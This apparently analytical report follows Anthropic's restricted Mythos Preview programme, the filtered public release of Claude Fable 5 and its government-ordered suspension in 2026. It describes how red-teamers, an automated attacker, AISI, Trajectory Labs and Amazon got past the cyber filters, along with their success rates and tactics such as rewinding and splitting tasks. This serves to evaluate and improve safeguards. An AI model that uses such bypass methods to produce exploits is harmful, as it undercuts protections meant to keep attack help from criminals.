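At the launch, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic said the model had found. Publishing the rest would have helped attackers, so outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out a report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that the two match. Until then, the researchers admit, a hash doesn't prove that the report contains anything.

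Some claims were easier to check. Anthropic had described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found the fix, dated 25 March, in OpenBSD's public records. The surrounding lines of code were about 27 years old.

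*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the launch had elements of a publicity stunt and compares it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the launch "fear-based marketing", though he was selling a competing product. Willison agreed that it had publicity value but thought the caution was justified. Maintainers of open-source software had recently said publicly that AI-written reports of flaws used to be mostly rubbish but were now often right.

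The most useful reply to the charge of hype is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit writing. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models about equal after comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. The partners had received the stronger version on 7 April, but AISI did not report on it until May.

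Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code. Partners also had a lot of free computing for the search, so the large number of flaws they found doesn't show how much better the model was for the same money.

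The evidence best supports Anthropic on writing reliable exploits, the skill that matters most to attackers. Defenders could already find many flaws with models anyone could buy, but writing reliable exploits was much harder without Mythos Preview.

### Who Anthropic let in

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It didn't explain how it chose them from the many that fit this description. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

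Partners could use the model only for defence. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices, and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. All partners used a hosted version of the model, through Anthropic or large cloud companies.

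On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, but the company didn't publish those requirements or how it made the estimate.

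The 100-million rule makes sense when access is scarce, but it would exclude a city hospital with a badly configured network. Repairing its suppliers' code wouldn't fix the hospital's own settings. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By June, about 200 organisations had been invited across both groups.

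The journalist Kelsey Piper, in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, raises a different concern about exclusivity, that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, but for the time being Anthropic chose the members and wrote the rules. It had briefed US officials before the launch, including the government's cyber agency, CISA, but Tech Brew (2026) reported that a group of uninvited users had the model before CISA did.

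### The uninvited users

Those users belonged to a private chat group on Discord. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that they got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was online, using details of Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

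SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That argument is hard to dismiss. His other conclusion, that China must already have the model, is a guess, since the group had help from an insider. Anthropic then invited three times as many organisations as it had started with, which made its unpublished security requirements even more important.

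Unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic could still shut the intruders out, because they hadn't copied the weights. But it had to notice them first, and the intruders reportedly still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story.

### Thousands of flaws and 97 patches

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had verified or patched. It withheld details to protect users, although a count of patches would have been of little use to an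 attacker.

Anthropic published much more detailed figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and classified 6,202 of them as high or critical severity.

| Anthropic's open-source scan by 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, at any severity | 1,587 |
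| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers agreed to receive before anyone had checked them.)

About 91% of the suspected flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to its dashboard, as quoted on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculates that about 6% of the reported flaws had known patches. The 1,596 flaws come from Anthropic's separate scan, though the Alliance counts them among the partners' 10,000.

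Each flaw takes a lot of human work. Somebody must reproduce it, judge its severity, check that no fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, must then design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was spending hours a day on security reports even before the launch.

Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out slower ones still in progress. On 22 May, maintainers still had 455 serious flaws without a known patch, and Anthropic had another 827 confirmed ones waiting to be reported. Maintainers had produced 75 patches in the 45 days since the launch. At that rate, they would need about two years to clear both groups. This estimate is probably too high, because many reports were recent and Anthropic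 may have missed some patches, although the model was still finding more flaws.

### Does finding flaws faster help defenders?

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maintainers can fix ten before attackers get a model like Mythos Preview. Attackers will then have 90 left to find, whether defenders found 20 or all 100. Finding more flaws helps mainly by letting the maintainers fix the worst ten first. The defenders' lead depends on how many fixes reach users in time. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had only about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws.

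A defender's knowledge of an unpatched flaw adds no danger as long as the report stays secret. But a large collection of such reports is worth stealing, and attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public record of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, and it wrote a working exploit without help. One difficult attack on Linux took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A user who installs updates once a month could therefore be in more danger just after a patch comes out. Fortune (2026) similarly argued that fast discovery and exploitation may leave defenders exposed while they are still patching.

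Defenders' lead is most convincing where an organisation fixes its own code and can send out updates quickly, as Mozilla does. Businesses using Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing their own software, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, so much of this work didn't depend on access to Mythos Preview. The lead is much smaller for volunteer projects and for equipment that its owners rarely update.

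It also depends on whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix. Stamos thought the supply might be huge but finite, or that each new model might uncover kinds of flaws nobody had imagined. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found no new kinds. In curl, the model found only one minor flaw. Both results are consistent with a finite supply, but they come from unusually well-tested software and are weak evidence of what stronger models might find.

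By June, Anthropic had accepted that finding flaws was no longer the main problem. It planned to shift its support towards reporting flaws, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

### The conditions for a wider release

Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it wanted to sell other Mythos-class models eventually. In April it said it first had to develop better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, especially in cybersecurity, and then test and improve them on a forthcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. Security professionals whose work the safeguards blocked would be able to apply for verified access.

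Trying the safeguards on an Opus model was a sensible way to find false positives, since ordinary programmers and security staff would send it much the same requests as they would send Mythos Preview. It was a weaker test of whether the safeguards could contain Mythos Preview, because testers can't learn much about the harm a missed request could do from a model that almost never completes an exploit. Anthropic didn't say how many attacks the safeguards had to withstand, how many harmless requests they were allowed to block, or whether it would test them again on the stronger model before release.

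Neither condition was about patching. Anthropic had withheld the model to give defenders time, but it could have met both conditions while most of the flaws it had reported were still open. It could also have required, for example, patches for 80% of the critical flaws reported before a certain date. That would have let slow maintainers delay the release, and rivals might have released similar models anyway. But it would have tied the length of the preview to how much time defenders needed.

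On 2 June, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cyber filters.

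## Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): public release behind cyber filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview in most areas, but filters were meant to stop it from answering requests for help with hacking and, in Claude's apps, to pass those requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised in April to try its new cyber safeguards on an Opus model first. It did so, but the filters it put on Fable 5 were much stricter than those it had used on Opus.

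### What the Opus releases tested

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, a step that Quartz (2026) connected to the company's plans for a broader release of Mythos-class models. Anthropic called it the first model to carry the new safeguards, which blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cyber uses. The company said it would learn from how these safeguards performed in real use. It also opened the Cyber Verification Program, the verified access it had promised security professionals.

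During training, Anthropic had also experimented with making Opus 4.7 worse specifically at cyber tasks. This made the release safer but the trial of the filters less informative, since an absence of misuse might be due to the model's weaker cyber skills rather than the filters. ITPro wanted to see the filters tested, because refusals don't guarantee that attackers can't use an ability the model still has.

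Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports one such test. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training, and had it try to get various models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns, could rewind the conversation when a filter blocked it, and could split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8, and most of them on Opus 4.6, which had no filters blocking cyber requests. The filters on Opus 4.7 may have stopped casual misuse, but they did little against a persistent attacker.

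When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it said Mythos-class models needed stronger cyber safeguards, but it didn't report what it had learned from six weeks of filtering requests to Opus 4.7. It gave no false positive rate or count of blocked attacks. At the Fable 5 launch, it said only that it had been improving the safeguards for the past few months. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Anthropic learned from real use.

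Opus 4.8 was more useful for testing the filters against attack. Anthropic put a close copy of Fable 5's filters on a modified version of Opus 4.8 and paid outsiders to attack it. Ordinary Opus customers were using the weaker standard filters, so the April plan produced some evidence about how hard the strict filters were to beat, but much less about how often they would interfere with normal work. Before the launch, only customers with early access to Fable 5 could have provided that second kind of evidence.

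### One model with two names

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day without the cyber filters. Only organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview could use Mythos 5.

The difference in hacking ability therefore comes from the safeguards around the model. When Anthropic tested the models on writing exploits for Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone using Fable 5 should do about as well as someone using Opus 4.8 if the filters work, but would have something close to Mythos 5 if they fail.

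Anthropic modelled the cyber filters on its two-stage system for biological weapons, in which a probe sends suspicious conversations to a classifier. It trained the cyber classifier on examples of prohibited conversations and on attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because it thought these tasks made widespread abuse possible.

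When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 in Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the customer gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry also went to Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts to train competing models on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic also announced in its launch post that it would keep all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

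### Four kinds of cyber request

Anthropic suspended the model in June and restored it on 1 July. It then published a detailed list of what the cyber filters should block, divided into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploits, simulated break-ins, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
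| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to break-ins | Allow, with some mistakes |

Defenders sometimes need to do things on the prohibited list, such as testing whether malware can evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these uses because they would help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work, but their legitimacy depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which a filter can't verify from the conversation alone.

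Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A simple calculation shows why a larger margin could make sense for Fable 5. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless request and H the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is worthwhile when the chance that a request is harmful exceeds

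C / (C + H).

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A stronger model makes a missed attack worse because it gives the attacker more help. A fallback reduces the harm of a mistaken block because the customer still gets an answer. If it halves that harm, the cut-off drops to about 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real harms are much harder to estimate.

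The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who finds a small gap in the filters may get only an answer that Anthropic blocked out of caution, not one that would help with an attack.

### A student's request

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave Reuters the example of a college student who asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a software package. The package might be a free tool for opening image files, and the student might want to help the volunteers who maintain it.

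The probe will probably flag the request, because many attacks also begin with a search for flaws. The classifier then rates the request's risk. Under Anthropic's categories, the request is low-risk if other public models could find the same flaws, and high-risk if they couldn't. But nobody knows what flaws the package contains until somebody has looked, so the rating is a guess. With a large safety margin, the classifier will often block the request even if it is low-risk.

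Opus 4.8 then does the search. The student probably loses little if the flaws are ordinary. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.1% of tasks and Mythos 5 on 83.8%. If the package has a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model would detect, neither the student nor a criminal who sends the same message will find it.

Next, the student asks for a working exploit to convince the maintainers that a flaw is serious. This request is high-risk, so Fable 5's filters should block it. Opus 4.8 also has cyber filters, and Anthropic recommended using it through the Cyber Verification Program for this sort of work. If the student instead asks Fable 5 to repair the flaw, the request counts as benign and should go through.

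### How hard were the filters to beat?

Anthropic reported at launch that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that nearly all of this testing was on the modified Opus 4.8.

| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
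| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a security testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | At least ten days | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks |

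Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when an attack failed, the likely reason was the filters. In tests on weaker models, a common problem is that attacks may fail because the model lacks skill.

But the bounty was less demanding than 1,000 hours suggests. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, which works out at about 36 seconds per attempt. Many attempts were therefore probably quick variations rather than long campaigns. Unlike real attackers, participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

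The private bounty's clean record is weak evidence that Fable 5's filters were as strong as the copy on Opus 4.8. The public bounty turned up 2 jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts. At that rate, there would be a 96% chance of seeing no jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions. Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to jailbreak, the chance would still have been about 67%.

The automated attacker provides better evidence, because Anthropic ran the same test on all the models. Its success rate fell from 57% on Opus 4.8 to 5% on Fable 5, and many of the tasks were simple. The drop may overstate how well the filters would do against an unfamiliar attacker, though, because Anthropic trained them on attacks from its own automated systems.

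AISI's testers, however, found a jailbreak within a few hours of getting the final filters. It produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but they were still testing, and working on changes that might make this possible, when Anthropic released the model.

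Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, had sent Fable 5 harmful single requests, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreaks. The two findings are compatible because the filters could stop jailbreaks that were already public, while experts who designed a new one for Fable 5 got past them the same day.

Anthropic said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They met that standard for long tasks but not for single questions. A skilled hacker who is stuck on one step could benefit from a single answer, whereas an amateur would need the model to do most of the work. At launch, the filters therefore protected better against amateurs than against skilled hackers. AISI cautioned that the time it spent testing didn't show how strong the filters were compared with others, because it had put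 much effort into adapting its methods to long tasks. A second attempt would presumably be faster.

Trajectory Labs used a jailbreak to get the modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company had developed the jailbreak on an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly another five days on a different technique without finding a universal jailbreak. The system card doesn't report a test of the first jailbreak on Fable 5. If it worked on that model, an attacker could use it to exploit Firefox successfully about ten times as often as with Opus 4.8.

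### Harmless requests that fell back

Anthropic said that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. This is reassuring for most customers, but it doesn't show how often security workers' sessions fell back. If 3% of all sessions were security work and every one of them fell back, the share of sessions without fallback could still be above 95%.

Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these requests seem to have been false positives by its own definition. Lee's tests were informal, but they suggest the filters were reacting to the subject of cybersecurity, not just to dangerous requests.

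Penn had warned customers in Fortune (2026) that some benign requests might fail at first, and said Anthropic wanted to make the model generally available safely as soon as it could. She called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Zvi Mowshowitz defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card, but argued that without the filters customers would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer to customers who complain about false positives, because even a defender whose every security question goes to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before the launch and gets a better model for other work. But it doesn't address concerns about attackers, who would also have had only Opus if Anthropic had waited.

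### Three statements in twelve days

On 28 May, Anthropic said it was making "swift progress" on stronger safeguards and expected to bring Mythos-class models to all customers in the coming weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported the plan the same day. On 2 June, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet built robust enough safeguards. On 9 June, it described its own as "now robust enough for a general release".

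These statements don't strictly contradict each other. The first was a forecast and the second described the situation that day, so Anthropic could have finished the work in the following week. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, which makes rapid progress plausible.

The testing schedule suggests that the filters were mostly built by 2 June or very soon after. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting its jailbreak to the launch version of the filters, and Anthropic published the result on 9 June. That version must have existed by about 4 June, or earlier if the five days were working days. AISI also had the final version for at least two days before the launch. Anthropic's confidence in the filters probably changed more during the week than the filters themselves did.

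Another part of the explanation is that Anthropic chose a filter that blocks most security work, which is much simpler to build than one that can tell a defender from an attacker. Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve precision later. It also concluded that, because of the filters, Fable 5 gave no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Anthropic's 2 June statement may have referred to safeguards that would let the public use more of a Mythos-class model's security skills. That would reconcile the statements, but Anthropic hasn't said this is what it meant.

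Neither explanation identifies the result that persuaded Anthropic to release the model, and Anthropic's written framework didn't supply a test either. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the framework's two cyber risk tiers, because the model couldn't yet run novel attacks entirely on its own, and voluntarily added the stricter filters. The closest thing to a standard was Anthropic's expectation that the filters would withstand experts for several days. The system card, published on release day, included both that expectation and AISI's finding that the filters had partly failed sooner.

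Anthropic also didn't explain why it released Fable 5 before AISI had finished testing. It had some good reasons not to wait, since no filter will ever be perfect and it could still fix or withdraw a hosted model. But AISI was already modifying an attack that might soon work on long tasks, and waiting another week or two would have been a short delay after a nine-week preview.

Commercial pressure could have influenced the timing. Reuters noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to go public and that a wider release could help Anthropic keep its momentum. Anthropic said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, but there is no direct evidence that investors or rivals determined the date. The public had access to Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic suspended it in response to a US government order prompted by another reported jailbreak.

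## The suspension and return of Fable 5 (12 June to 1 July 2026)

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ended Fable 5's public release after three days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

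According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence, "until further notice", before any foreign national could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He had not formally banned the models.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public | Open to selected organisations |
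| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Lutnick approves more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Back for some US organisations, with talks continuing about the rest |

### What Amazon reported

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic later said the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials hadn't released much about what had alarmed them.

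Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

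If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, the answers Amazon obtained added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The technique had also still bypassed the filters, even if it obtained little of value. It matters more whether the same technique would have produced attacks that only a Mythos-class model can write. Anthropic said that the technique had only got through low-risk requests, which the filters block as a safety margin. It didn't publish results from attempts to push the technique further.

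### The government's account

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw Lutnick's letter but described it differently. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick seems to have named the kind of risk the law requires without giving the facts behind it.

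Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

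A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to get past, but concern about who was using Mythos might. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Semafor also cited unnamed sources who said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for that suspicion. If it was correct, the government had a much better reason to act quickly than Anthropic's account suggests.

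The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best public case for intervention. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without filters, so if people could easily bypass them, the public had access to a model Anthropic considered unsafe. This argument is persuasive, but Anthropic disputed that the filters were easy to bypass, and Amazon's published results don't settle the question.

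The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Amodei did argue to officials that the jailbreak was narrow, but an Anthropic source told Axios that he did so after the government had said it would impose the controls. If so, he was contesting a decision already made rather than refusing a request.

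Officials may also have known a good deal about the filters already, since a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Relations were already bad because the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history makes it reasonable to ask whether security was the only motive, but it isn't evidence that the security concern was false.

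### An unusual use of export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain.

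The law firm calls the approach novel because Anthropic's customers never receive the model, but send requests to servers and get answers back. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated this kind of remote use as outside export law. A bill in Congress would give the department the power that Lutnick seems to have assumed he already had. The military intelligence rule is also tied to specific countries, whereas the order covered every foreign national. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

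### What changed before the models came back

Sacks said the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable 5 would then return to general release (Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). According to a summary in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026), WIRED reported that officials wanted a far harsher condition, under which the model would stay offline unless Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its safeguards. WIRED also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found ways to disable some of the safeguards.

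No developer could have met the harsher condition. That month, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Lutnick's department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* The outcome was much closer to what Sacks had asked for.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said that whatever got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred attempts would also give its monitoring systems many chances to detect the activity. A bigger limitation is that the figure covers only one technique, so it is little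 evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that Amazon hadn't reported.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that some users complained within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that Fable 5 wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Many of these users had no interest in hacking, so the fix restricted their work and gave them little benefit.

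Retraining probably took up only part of the time Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic's 2025 tests had suggested that retraining and deploying a classifier would take days at most. Distinguishing Amazon's technique from normal programming may have been harder, but Anthropic and the government were also negotiating almost daily over broader terms.

As part of those terms, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for the tests and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. The commitments don't include a minimum testing period or define which results would delay a release. They would have made little difference to Fable 5 if, as Anthropic's side says, the government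 had already tested and approved it.

### What CAISI concluded

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this assessment. The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

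The public therefore has only Anthropic's one-sentence summary of a favourable review of its own product. Some commentators claimed more than Anthropic had. Resilient Cyber, for example, wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic had reported only a general opinion about the safeguards.

The summary is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI thought the original filters were extraordinarily strong, it is odd that the government cited CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk behind the shutdown. CAISI might have formed its opinion only during the suspension, or thought that even very strong filters left too much risk in such a capable model. The second possibility would matter for every later release, because better filters alone might then not be enough.

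### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
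| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula has missed something, such as the lack of a quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

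Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today gives them no new capability, since every security scanner already detects it.

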